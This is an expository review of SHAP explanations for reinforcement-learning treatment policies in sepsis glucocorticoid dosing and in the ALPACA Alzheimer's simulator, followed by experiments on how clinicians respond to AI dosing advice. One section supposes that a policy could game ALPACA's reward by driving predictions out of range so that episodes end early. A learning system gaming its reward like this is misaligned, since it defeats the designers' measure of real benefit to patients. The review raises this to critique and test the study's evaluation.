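The OVISS study ranked inputs only for its policy. A later study of glucocorticoids in sepsis ranked them for both its policy and clinicians' decisions. The two rankings were very similar, even though the policy and the clinicians often treated different numbers of patients. Glucocorticoids such as hydrocortisone reduce inflammation but can also weaken the immune response to the infection. According to *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines suggest them for adults with septic shock, with low certainty, and do not specify a norepinephrine dose at which to start them.

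### Daily doses and their estimated returns

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with conservative Q-learning on 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV and tested it on 372 patients from eICU, a database that covers many US hospitals. The policy chooses one dose a day for up to seven days in intensive care, from ten categories: none, 50 to 400 mg in steps of 50, and more than 400 mg. The researchers converted all doses to their hydrocortisone equivalents, counting 1 mg of prednisone as 4 mg and 1 mg of methylprednisolone as 5 mg.

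The state has 17 inputs:

- gender, age and weight;
- temperature, heart rate, respiratory rate, systolic blood pressure and oxygen saturation;
- the SOFA score and a sedation score;
- two clotting times, blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, base excess (a measure of acid–base balance) and glucose;
- the total volume of intravenous fluid.

The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death. A second version adds a small daily term:

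$$0.1\,\mathrm{clip}\Bigl(\frac{\text{SOFA}_t-\text{SOFA}_{t+1}}{4}\Bigr)+0.05\,\mathrm{clip}\Bigl(\frac{E_t-E_{t+1}}{100}\Bigr)$$

Here *E* is the amount by which glucose exceeds 180 mg/dl, and "clip" keeps each fraction between −1 and 1. These terms can therefore add at most 0.15 a day to a patient's reward.

Fitted Q-evaluation put the expected return in MIMIC-IV at 1.94 for the policy and 1.84 for the clinicians. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the reward. Since 38.6% of the patients died, the clinicians' average return from survival and death alone is 0.23. Seven days of the maximum daily bonus would raise it to 1.28. Even a patient who survived, whose SOFA score fell from the cohort's median of 6 to 0, and whose glucose stayed below 180 would have a return of only about 1.15.

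The evaluation may have used a different reward scale, although the main article does not mention one. If the scale was the same, fitted Q-evaluation overestimated the clinicians' return by more than 0.5, at least five times the difference between the clinicians and the policy. The eICU estimates are doubtful too, because the clinicians' estimated return was lower there (1.71) even though a smaller share of patients died (32.3%).

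### Eighty patients or 173

The SHAP analysis ranked gender, heart rate, systolic pressure and respiratory rate among the leading inputs for both the policy and the clinicians. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy used information clinicians would recognise. They also state that SHAP explains the learned policy and is not evidence of causal treatment effects.

The similar rankings did not lead to similar treatment rates in eICU. These are the shares of patients who would receive a glucocorticoid on the first day:

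| | Clinicians | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 62.80% | 55.41% |
| eICU | 46.51% | 21.51% |

In eICU, the clinicians treated 173 of the 372 patients on the first day and the policy would have treated 80, so they disagreed about at least 93 patients and at most 253. The two treatment rates are much closer in MIMIC-IV, but the clinicians and the policy could still have disagreed about anywhere from 7% to 82% of patients, because similar rates can refer to different people.

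A direct agreement rate would settle this. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues, 2023) reported one for a policy trained on 3,051 admissions in Amsterdam. Out of five dose categories, the policy chose the same one as the clinicians on 59% of days. It withheld corticosteroids on 62% of days, compared with 52% for the clinicians. The researchers had expected some bias toward withholding the drugs, because clinicians gave them to sicker patients, whose outcomes were worse. The same bias could have made the policy of Zhang and colleagues more sparing with corticosteroids.

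### One ranking, two dosing rules

Suppose half of all patients have low systolic pressure, half have a fast heart rate, and the two are unrelated. Clinicians give 100 mg for low pressure and another 50 mg for a fast heart rate. A policy also gives 100 mg for low pressure, but adds the 50 mg for a normal heart rate instead of a fast one.

| Patient | Clinicians' dose | Policy's dose | Heart-rate attribution, clinicians | Heart-rate attribution, policy |
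|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, fast heart rate | 150 mg | 100 mg | +25 | −25 |
| Low pressure, normal heart rate | 100 mg | 150 mg | −25 | +25 |
| Normal pressure, fast heart rate | 50 mg | 0 | +25 | −25 |
| Normal pressure, normal heart rate | 0 | 50 mg | −25 | +25 |

The two policies would have identical bar charts, with a global importance of 50 mg for blood pressure and 25 mg for heart rate. They also have the same average dose, 75 mg, but no patient receives the same dose from both.

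Policies with different thresholds can also have the same SHAP chart. In the vasopressin example, a policy that started the drug in 80% of hours and one that started it in 20% had the same bar for the norepinephrine dose.

*$\phi$-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that an input can have the greatest global importance but no overall direction. The proof uses an output that depends on the square of one input, so very low and very high values have the same effect. A policy that raised the dose for both hypothermia and fever would behave like this.

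They propose printing a regression coefficient next to each importance value, to show whether the output tends to rise or fall with the input. The table also includes the coefficient's uncertainty, how well the regression reproduces the model's output, and how much the coefficients vary when the data are resampled. In the dosing example, the coefficients for heart rate would have opposite signs. For the temperature rule, the coefficient could be close to zero, and the poor fit would show readers that a straight line does not describe the rule.

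### Explaining the disagreement itself

Comparing signed attributions for the same patient is more informative than comparing two rankings. For the patient with low blood pressure and a fast heart rate, the clinicians' waterfall plot rises from 75 mg to 125 mg for blood pressure and then to 150 mg for heart rate. The policy's plot also rises to 125 mg for blood pressure, but then falls to 100 mg for heart rate. Subtracting the clinicians' attributions from the policy's gives 0 for blood pressure and −50 mg for heart rate, so heart rate accounts for the whole difference in dose.

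To compare SHAP values for the clinicians with those for the policy, both sets must use the same reference patients, as with two Q-values, and explain the same kind of output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that the relative global importance of two inputs can change depending on whether the values explain a model's log-odds, its probability or its yes-or-no decision. A SHAP chart for the clinicians' probability of treating is therefore a poor match for one for the policy's recommended dose.

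In eICU, the most useful patients to examine would be those whom clinicians treated on the first day but the policy would not have. Researchers could average the differences in attribution over this group to see which inputs account for the disagreement. They would first need to check that the clinician model predicts treatment for these patients, because otherwise its output matches the policy's and there is no disagreement between the two to explain.

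SHAP could also help explain why the same policy treated 55% of patients on the first day in MIMIC-IV but only 22% in eICU. The policy was fixed after training, so the difference must come from its inputs. Severity is not an obvious explanation, because the eICU patients had a higher median SOFA score (9 versus 6). They were also less deeply sedated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy may start treatment only when physiological signs are more definite, but the SHAP ranking does not show which signs.

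If researchers used SHAP to explain the policy's decision about whether to treat each eICU patient, with the MIMIC-IV patients as the reference, the average attributions would add up to the drop of 33.9 percentage points. If the sedation score accounted for most of that drop, clinicians might suspect that the policy was responding to differences in sedation practice between hospitals.

### What the 17 inputs leave out

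Zhang and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, to narrow 29 candidate inputs to the 17 that helped to predict death in hospital. This selects for prognostic factors, and could exclude a reason for prescribing a glucocorticoid if it doesn't predict death. For example, a patient who takes prednisone every day at home usually needs to continue some form of it in hospital, whatever her risk of dying. LASSO also tends to keep only one of several closely related inputs, and SHAP may then attribute the effect of all of them to that one.

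The final list of 17 inputs has no vasopressor dose, lactate or ventilator setting, although the SOFA score partly reflects vasopressors and breathing support. In the Amsterdam study, which had 277 inputs, vasopressor use and PEEP (the pressure that a ventilator maintains between breaths) were much more important for the clinicians than for the policy. The policy also made little use of lactate. The largest contrasts were thus in inputs that the 17-input policy did not have. Without a vasopressor dose, a clinician model must use substitutes such as systolic pressure and heart rate, which may make the clinicians look more like the policy.

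The contrast in Amsterdam is uncertain because Bologheanu and colleagues used a neural-network attribution method for the policy but random-forest importance for the clinicians. Having more inputs also created a problem, because protein in the cerebrospinal fluid ranked high for the policy although clinicians rarely measure it. The researchers suspect that the policy was responding to the fact that the test had been done, which suggests a neurological diagnosis.

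Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion of the SHAP results that prior glucocorticoid exposure "reflected treatment history", but they do not include it in their list of 17 inputs. If the list is complete, SHAP cannot have assigned it any credit, and the policy could not distinguish a patient on the third day of treatment from an untreated patient with the same measurements. They interpret glucose as a safety signal, but it might also partly indicate prior treatment. Glucocorticoids raise glucose, so a high value may mean that the patient is already taking the drug.

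The choice of patients also limits the explanation, because the study excluded everyone without recorded glucocorticoid treatment. *Lymphopenia and elevated NLR identify patients with septic shock who may benefit* also used MIMIC-IV, and only 1,009 of its 5,533 stays with septic shock (18%) included a corticosteroid. A similar exclusion there would have removed the other 82%.

A policy trained only on recipients can learn on which days clinicians gave a dose, but its training data include no patients whom they decided not to treat at all. The inputs that separate recipients from other patients may therefore rank low. *Causal deep learning to personalize medicine* compared 1,378 sepsis admissions with corticosteroids and 1,542 without, again in Amsterdam. Sex, weight and heart rate were similar, but the treated patients had higher lactate and vasopressor doses, and 88% of them were on a ventilator,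 compared with 70% of the others. Sex and heart rate could therefore rank first in a chart of recipients even if they have little to do with who receives corticosteroids.

### Gender as a leading input

Zhang and colleagues count gender among the "fundamental physiological indicators" that influenced both the policy and the clinicians. Unlike heart rate, gender does not change during a stay, so it cannot by itself explain why treatment starts or stops partway through. It can only raise or lower the recommended dose for one group of patients, or change how the policy responds to other inputs. The main article does not report which gender received more glucocorticoids.

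Gender may rank high because clinicians treat men and women differently. *Sepsis Presentation, Interventions, and Outcome Differences Among Men and Women*, a study of about a million emergency patients, found that women received fewer vasopressors and had lower mortality. *Interactions between Gender and Sepsis*, a review, describes a study of 18,757 patients in which women had lower odds of invasive ventilation (odds ratio 0.81). Since clinicians often add hydrocortisone when a patient needs vasopressors, a model without a vasopressor input could attribute some of the difference in treatment to gender.

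Body size is another possible explanation, but weight is already an input, and hospitals often give hydrocortisone at a fixed dose. In *Impact of sex on outcomes in septic shock patients treated with hydrocortisone* (Moustafa, Montasser and colleagues, 2025), all 621 patients received 200 mg a day. Doctors may have adjusted doses of other glucocorticoids for weight, though.

In the same cohort, gender could stand in for a diagnosis. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), whose flare-ups doctors often treat with glucocorticoids, affected 40% of the men and 21% of the women. Suppose clinicians gave glucocorticoids to every patient with COPD and to nobody else. A clinician model that received gender but not COPD would give every man a 40% probability of treatment and every woman 21%. If the reference group had equal numbers of men and women, SHAP would attribute +0.095 to gender for every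 man and −0.095 for every woman, although no clinician had considered gender.

A policy might also have learned that the drug works differently in men and women, but the evidence for such a difference is weak. Moustafa and colleagues found higher 28-day mortality in men than in women (47.2% against 36.7%) and suggested that women may benefit more from hydrocortisone. Their study had no untreated patients, so men might have died more often without the drug too. *Association between hydrocortisone use and outcomes in sepsis patients* included untreated patients and found no statistically significant interaction between hydrocortisone and sex.

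Scaling could also contribute. For the LASSO step, the researchers rescaled each continuous input so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. If the policy network received the inputs in this form, a typical heart rate might be only 0.1 from the average, because a few extreme values stretch the range. Gender, coded as 0 or 1, is always about 0.5 from the average. In a linear model with equal weights, gender would then have five times more global importance than heart rate. Training can offset this by giving heart rate a larger weight, but may not do so fully.

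The ranking may also depend on the training run. In *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022) trained a policy for fluids and vasopressors ten times and used random forests to rank the inputs each time. Gender was among the leading inputs on average, but the ranges for these inputs overlapped so much that the researchers judged the method unhelpful for evaluating the policy.

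None of this rules out an unfair pattern, such as a policy that withholds a useful drug from women because clinicians did so in the past. Researchers can study such patterns by applying the Shapley formula to the difference between groups instead of the recommended dose. For a glucocorticoid policy, *v(S)* could be the share of men treated minus the share of women treated, and the attributions would add up to that gap.

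With this kind of target, *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) found that marital status contributed heavily to a difference between the sexes in a model trained on census data. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026), also using census data, identified age, working hours and marital status as sources of gender unfairness. A treatment policy could likewise produce a gap between the sexes through weight or haemoglobin, even if gender itself had a short bar in the SHAP chart.

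A gap in treatment rates between men and women may be fair, because they may differ in how often they need the drug. If more men have COPD, equal rates could mean that some of them go without treatment. Researchers would have to compare men and women with the same clinical need, which requires data such as COPD and vasopressor dose that are not among the 17 inputs. They could also switch each patient's recorded gender, leave the other 16 inputs unchanged and count how many recommended doses change. This would measure the policy's direct use of gender, but not differences that arise through weight or haemoglobin.

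## A simulated Alzheimer's clinic: checking attributions by changing the patient

Switching a patient's recorded gender and rerunning a policy shows whether the recommendation changes, but not what would then happen to the patient. A simulator can show both for simulated patients. *ALPACA* (Brady and Yeh, 2026) presents a simulator for choosing drugs in Alzheimer's disease and uses SHAP to explain four policies that learned in it. In its most surprising result, higher levels of tau, a protein that forms tangles in nerve cells as the disease advances, made the policies less likely to choose Alzheimer's drugs.

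### How the simulator works

The core of ALPACA is CAST, a neural network that predicts a patient's condition at the next visit from her earlier visits, her drugs and the time between visits. Its data come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), an observational study, and cover 12,984 visits by 1,905 people.

The state has 21 inputs. Twelve are continuous: a memory score, an executive function score, tau, amyloid-β (the protein in Alzheimer's plaques), age and seven brain volumes from MRI. The other nine encode sex and race. At each six-month step, the policy switches 17 options on or off. One is "No Medication", another is "AD Treatment" (donepezil, rivastigmine or memantine), and the rest include statins, antihypertensives, diabetes drugs and supplements. The state doesn't include blood pressure or blood sugar, so a policy cannot use them to choose antihypertensives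 or diabetes drugs, as clinicians usually do.

Each simulated patient starts with values drawn from a statistical model of the ADNI participants and continues for up to 22 steps, or 11 years. The reward depends only on the change in the memory score *M*:

$$r_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Bigl(10\cdot\frac{M_{t+1}-M_t}{0.424},\,-10,\,10\Bigr)$$

The 0.424 is the standard error of a difference between two memory scores, assuming a test–retest reliability of 0.91. A 0.1 rise in the score earns about 2.4 points.

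Two rules can end an episode early. A policy that combines "No Medication" with a drug, or selects nothing, receives a reward of −10. If CAST predicts a value more than three standard deviations from the training average, the reward is 0. Brady and Yeh intended this second rule to stop policies from earning reward from CAST's errors.

In validation, CAST received the first visit of people whose records it had not been trained on, along with the drugs they went on to take. It then predicted all their later visits, using each prediction as input for the next. The predicted changes did not differ significantly from the real ones. This is a demanding test because errors can accumulate, but a non-significant difference does not prove that the two match. The test also covered only the treatments each person actually received.

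### Four policies and three baselines

Brady and Yeh trained policies for cognitively impaired patients with four algorithms (PPO, A2C, SAC and BDQ). They compared these policies with no medication, a clinician model, and a heuristic that gives "AD Treatment" when the memory score is below −0.1 and nothing otherwise. The clinician model got 91% of individual drug classes right but reproduced the full combination in only 19.9% of cases.

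Every policy treated the same 1,000 simulated patients. The last column gives a rough episode length, calculated by dividing the total reward by the reward per step. The numbers for SAC are too small for this calculation.

| Policy | Total reward | Reward per step | Final memory score | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medication | −17.81 | −0.95 | −1.53 | 19 |
| Heuristic | −15.10 | −0.79 | −1.42 | 19 |
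| Clinician model | −13.72 | −0.73 | −1.36 | 19 |
| BDQ | −7.25 | −0.47 | −0.98 | 15 |
| A2C | −0.66 | −0.06 | −0.59 | 11 |
| SAC | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.76 | – |
| PPO | 3.38 | 0.27 | −0.46 | 12–13 |

All four learned policies did better than the baselines. The rewards imply that the average patient started with a memory score of about −0.78, so PPO's patients ended with better memories than they started with, which would be extraordinary for existing drugs.

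The Alzheimer's drugs seem to explain little of PPO's advantage. The heuristic, which uses only those drugs, scored 2.7 points more than no medication, whereas PPO scored 21.2 points more. Most of PPO's advantage probably came from other drugs or from the way its episodes ended.

### The case for a treatment window

The main SHAP chart pools all four policies' attributions for two outputs, the probabilities of "No Medication" and "AD Treatment". Most of the pattern matches what a neurologist would expect. Better memory and a larger hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, made "No Medication" more likely. Larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that expand as brain tissue shrinks, made "AD Treatment" more likely.

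Higher tau had the opposite effect, lowering the attribution towards "AD Treatment" and raising it towards "No Medication", even though tau is a marker of disease. Brady and Yeh suggest that the policies had learned a treatment window, treating while the disease can still be modified and holding back once it is too advanced to respond. They cite a trial of the drug donanemab in which people with high tau benefited less. They conclude that ALPACA provides "clinically meaningful learning signals, rather than opportunities for reward hacking", which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the environment.

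This reading has good support. The reward does not include tau, so it did not specify how the policies should use the measurement. If a policy simply treated the sickest patients, high tau would push it in the same direction as poor memory. Here the two had opposite effects, which suggests that the policies had learned something about who responds to treatment. If they had been exploiting numerical quirks, irrelevant inputs such as race might well have dominated the chart. All four algorithms also produced the same pattern, which makes an accident less likely.

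### How a flaw could produce the same chart

The donanemab trial is weak support because ALPACA does not offer donanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid from the brain. The three drugs in "AD Treatment" instead act on chemical signalling between nerve cells and mainly relieve symptoms. Advanced disease is not in itself a reason to withhold them. US regulators approved memantine only for moderate to severe dementia, according to *Association of Concomitant Use of Cholinesterase Inhibitors or Memantine With Cognitive Decline*.

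The pattern was reversed in a related disease, dementia with Lewy bodies. *Biomarker‐informed differences in treatment‐associated cognitive decline in dementia with Lewy bodies* compared patients who took cholinesterase inhibitors, the class that includes donepezil and rivastigmine, with patients who took neither these drugs nor memantine. Among patients with positive Alzheimer's biomarkers, users lost 1.5 points a year on a standard cognitive test and nonusers lost 3.3. Among those with negative biomarkers, the rate of decline did not differ significantly. The comparison was not randomised, but it gives no reason to assume that more Alzheimer's pathology means less benefit from these drugs.

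CAST could also have learned a false treatment effect from ADNI. At the start of that study, 84.6% of participants with dementia took a cholinesterase inhibitor, compared with 44.0% of those with mild cognitive impairment. People on the drugs were more impaired and declined faster. *Statistical Disease Progression Modeling in Alzheimer Disease* explains that faster decline in treated patients need not be a side effect because, for example, the drugs may keep people well enough to meet a study's entry criteria later in their disease.

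An invented example shows how such records could create a treatment window. The drug improves the yearly change in memory by 0.1 for everyone. Among high-tau patients, half are declining quickly for a reason missing from the records, and doctors treat exactly those patients. The treated patients lose 0.3 a year and would have lost 0.4 without the drug. The untreated, slower half lose 0.1. Among low-tau patients, doctors prescribe regardless of how fast a patient is declining.

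| | Low tau | High tau |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of the drug | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Effect in the records, which the simulator learns | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Policy trained in the simulator | Treats | Withholds |

If half of the reference patients have high tau, high tau receives an attribution of −0.5 towards treatment. The drug works equally well at low and high tau, but this attribution makes it look as if there is a treatment window. The simulator would still pass a validation like CAST's, because it correctly predicts what happened to treated and untreated patients. The heuristic's small gain over no medication suggests that CAST learned a benefit on average, but this average could combine a real benefit at low tau with a false harm at high tau.

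### Reward hacking with sensible inputs

SHAP is poor evidence against reward hacking, because a policy can use clinically meaningful inputs to exploit a flaw. An untreated patient in ALPACA loses almost one point per step. A policy that pushed one of the predicted measurements out of range would end the episode at a reward of 0 and avoid all later losses. To time this well, it would have to detect which patients were about to decline, and memory, hippocampal volume and tau would be the natural inputs for that.

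The results give some reason to check for this. PPO and A2C episodes seem to have ended after about six years, compared with more than nine for the baselines, so the final memory scores may describe patients at different stages. Both policies also earned lower rewards than their memory scores imply. From a starting score of −0.78, the final scores correspond to about 7.4 points for PPO and 4.4 for A2C, but their total rewards were 3.38 and −0.66. The gaps could come from penalties for forbidden combinations, memory gains in a final step that earned nothing, or gains above the limit of 10 points.

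None of this shows that the policies had learned to end episodes. PPO earned a positive reward per step, so ending an episode early would increase its total reward only if it could predict losses. Brady and Yeh could settle the question by reporting how long the episodes lasted and why they ended.

### What pooling can hide

Suppose that for a patient with high tau, tau's attribution towards "AD Treatment" is +0.05 for PPO and SAC, −0.05 for A2C and −0.25 for BDQ. The average is −0.05, even though high tau makes treatment more likely under PPO and SAC, the two policies with the highest rewards. A beeswarm plot of the pooled values would show dots on both sides of zero, but not which policy each dot came from.

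The four outputs may not be comparable either. PPO and A2C produce a probability for each option, BDQ compares Q-values, and the SAC version produces continuous numbers that a threshold turns into on or off. Brady and Yeh do not explain how they put all four on a probability scale. They acknowledge that the effects on "No Medication" varied in size between the policies, and they include heatmaps of the attributions in an appendix.

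The two tau results are also weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. The rules forbid combining "No Medication" with a drug, so an input that raises the probability of one will tend to lower the probability of the other.

### A test by intervention

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested saliency maps as explanations of game-playing agents by changing the game. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. Earlier papers had based 46 claims about agents on such maps and gave further evidence for only three.

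In the game Amidar, saliency maps highlighted the displayed score, as if the agent used it to find its way. When Atrey and colleagues altered the score, the agent earned fewer points, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the highlighting hardly changed. In Breakout, the maps highlighted a tunnel through a wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent aimed at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, but it did not. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

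For tau in ALPACA, such an experiment could have six steps:

1. State the claim in a form that can fail. Here it has two parts: the policy treats less when tau is high, and treatment helps less when tau is high.
2. Make two copies of each simulated patient, change only tau in one, and compare the probability of "AD Treatment". Both tau values should be plausible given the patient's other measurements.
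3. Change tau again, but let the measurements that depend on it respond. As with causal replacement, this requires assumptions, for example that tau affects hippocampal volume and memory but not age.
4. Show the policy a false tau value while the simulated patient keeps the true one, then let both run on for several years. Any difference in memory comes from how the policy uses tau, as in an outcome explanation, and not from tau's effect on the disease.
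5. Override the policy. Give "AD Treatment" to one copy of each patient and withhold it from another, at low and at high tau, and keep all other drugs the same.
6. Repeat the test for each of the four policies, for retrained versions of the policies and CAST, and with a different rule for values that go out of range.

Step 2 needs only the policy, so researchers could also apply it to a policy learned from hospital records. The later steps require a simulator, because each real patient has only one course of disease and one treatment history.

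Step 5 directly tests the treatment window. If treatment improves the simulated memory score after five years by 0.20 at low tau but by only 0.02 at high tau, the window exists in the simulator. If the gain is 0.20 at both levels, the policies are withholding a useful drug from high-tau patients, even though the SHAP chart is the same as in the first case.

Brady and Yeh provided much of what this test needs: the simulator, the policies, the attributions and 1,000 starting patients that every policy treated. But they compared different policies on the same patients and did not change any patient's tau. Their comparison of the heuristic with no medication comes closest to step 5. Because it averages over all levels of tau, it cannot show whether the benefit shrinks as tau rises.

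### From simulated to real patients

The invented policy in the tau table would pass every step. Raising tau would make it withhold the drug, and forcing it to treat high-tau patients would worsen their simulated memory by 0.2 a year. The explanation would correctly describe both the policy and the simulator, but real high-tau patients would miss the 0.1 a year that the drug would give them.

More records of the same kind would not expose the error. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) call a simulator correct if, for every possible sequence of treatments, its predictions have the same distribution as the outcomes real patients would have. They show that observational data can reveal particular errors in a simulator but cannot establish that it is correct without strong assumptions, such as no unmeasured confounders. They developed a statistical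 test for such errors and applied it to a physiology simulator, using data from sepsis patients in MIMIC-III.

Brady and Yeh accept that their simulations cannot establish causality, and they propose using ALPACA to generate hypotheses for trials. Tr ​ials could also improve the simulator. Johansson and a co-author fitted another Alzheimer's simulator to ADNI, but based some of its components on the results of treatment trials. Researchers could test the treatment window by using ALPACA to simulate a completed placebo-controlled trial of donepezil that had measured tau, then comparing the simulated and real benefits at each level of tau. A mismatch would count against the window, while a match would support it for donepezil, over the length of the trial and in patients like the participants.

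## How clinicians respond to explanations

A clinician who sees a SHAP plot may understand it, like it, change a prescription because of it, or use it to reject bad advice. Each can happen without the others. Suppose a plot attributes most of a recommended vasopressor dose to low blood pressure. One physician could read it correctly, find it helpful and still prescribe what she had already planned. Another could raise the dose because the reason sounds right, even though the higher dose is dangerous.

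The experiments that most closely resemble bedside use of a treatment policy concern fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. Most used explanations other than SHAP, and in one the researchers wrote the advice themselves. Vasopressor doses below are in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

### The same advice with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested whether an explanation changed what doctors prescribed. They showed patient records on a computer to 86 intensive-care doctors, who chose a dose of fluid and of vasopressor for the next hour. The advice came from a learned policy, the AI Clinician. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients, some under each of four conditions:

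- the patient's data alone;
- the data and the doses that other clinicians had given to similar patients;
- the data and the AI Clinician's doses;
- the data, the AI Clinician's doses and an explanation.

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare doses for that patient.

The explanation listed five inputs but did not use SHAP. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups of similar patients, and the list ranked inputs by how close the patient's values were to her group's average. A temperature exactly at the average would rank higher than a lactate level far above it. Such a list can show how the patient is typical of her group, but it is a poor guide to why the policy recommended the dose, because it would stay the same if the policy recommended a different dose for the whole group.

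These are the average differences from the doses that doctors chose with the patient's data alone:

| Added information | Fluid (ml/h) | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Other clinicians' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's doses and an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI Clinician's advice changed prescriptions significantly, but the explanation had no additional effect. Doctors spent about as long on a case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), so they probably did not study it for long. The measured differences in prescriptions include changes in either direction, and they cannot show whether treatment improved, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients.

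Doctors did not find the explanations very useful. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated their usefulness at 2.22 and senior doctors at 1.97. These ratings were unrelated to how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, so asking doctors how useful they found the explanations would not have identified those who were influenced by them. Several participants said the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. This is not surprising, since a blood test could reach the top of the list just because its result was average for the group.

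Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanation had no effect. The advice alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to it, or the explanation may have been too basic. Doctors may also have formed a habit of using or ignoring the explanation after many similar cases. The experiment is good evidence about the particular list the doctors saw, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a SHAP plot of the recommended dose.

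### SHAP for the patient's state

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, did use SHAP, though not for the dose. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with records from 18,143 patients in MIMIC-IV and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients. The display changed with each patient, always in the same order:

1. no advice;
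2. the recommendation in words;
3. the recommendation and a SHAP chart of five inputs;
4. the recommendation and a bar chart of five alternative treatments, ranked by the policy's estimate of their value and coloured by how often clinicians had used them.

To produce the SHAP chart, the researchers trained a tree-based classifier for each of the 750 groups to predict whether a patient belonged to it. The chart therefore showed why a patient was in a group, not why the policy recommended more vasopressor for that group. It would have looked the same if the policy had recommended less.

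Clinicians found the advice more useful with either chart than in words alone, and the charts gave them more confidence in their own decisions. The charts did not appear to change how often they agreed with the advice. As in the experiment with 86 doctors, liking an explanation did not necessarily lead clinicians to change a prescription.

Both results have weaknesses. The charts always came after the plain recommendation, so the clinicians' familiarity with the system could have raised the ratings. Each clinician made only one decision with each display, so the study could easily have missed a small effect on agreement. Agreement is also an imprecise measure of influence. The study reduced each choice to increasing, decreasing or not changing fluid and vasopressor. For two of the four patients, the recommendation in these terms matched the choice most attending physicians made without advice.

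The recordings were more informative than the agreement rate. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, while others accepted at least part of it every time. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The rest followed, rejected or postponed separate parts of a recommendation, which the researchers call negotiating. For example, a clinician might give the recommended fluid but wait before increasing the vasopressor.

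A policy is harder to evaluate when clinicians follow only part of its recommendations. A policy that recommends fluid and vasopressor together may predict a good return for the combination but a poor one for the fluid alone. Off-policy evaluation of the full policy does not estimate the outcomes of this partial use. A clinician who is about to leave out one treatment needs to know which inputs support it, so a SHAP plot for the combined treatment would not help her much. Separate plots for the fluid dose and the vasopressor dose would help more.

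### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Neither experiment could test whether doctors reject bad advice, because neither had a standard for judging the advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, solved this by writing the advice themselves. They tested 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the gaze of the 19 of these physicians whose eye movements the equipment could record reliably. This group had a lower share of senior physicians than the full group.

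Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor. A large screen then displayed a recommendation, and the physician could change the prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme over- or underdoses, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The physicians believed the recommendations came from a system that had performed well on past records.

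The screen showed four explanations at the same time as the advice:

- a sentence comparing the Q-value of the recommended dose with the Q-values of alternatives;
- the predicted change in short-term mortality;
- the five most important inputs;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system's training.

The researchers based these explanations on real types used for reinforcement learning, but the system was fictitious. They do not call the ranking of inputs SHAP.

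Physicians also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The article's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% for safe advice does not. Physicians asked for a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so a comparable figure for safe advice would be between 36% and 65%. The difference between unsafe and safe advice is therefore smaller than the abstract suggests.

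Physicians would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead, including about six for which they did not ask for help. Junior physicians asked for a senior opinion more often than senior physicians did (70% against 28%). The nurse then tried to change each physician's mind about one of the unsafe recommendations, and two junior physicians gave in and accepted a dose they had wanted to stop.

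### Rejecting a dose but moving towards it

Physicians changed their prescription in 46% of all cases. After safe advice, they changed the fluid dose by an average of 80 ml/h and the vasopressor dose by 0.01. After unsafe advice, the average changes were 40 ml/h and 0.08. Physicians changed the vasopressor dose eight times as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice, although they usually said they would stop the unsafe advice from being carried out.

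A measure of influence that both articles use helps to explain this:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice, so a physician who rejects an extreme dose may still move some way towards it. Influence is the change in the physician's dose divided by the gap between her planned dose and the advised one. Suppose she plans a dose of 0.10. If the advice is 0.15 and she settles on 0.11, the influence is 0.2. If the advice is 0.60 and she settles on 0.20, the influence is again 0.2, but she has doubled the dose.

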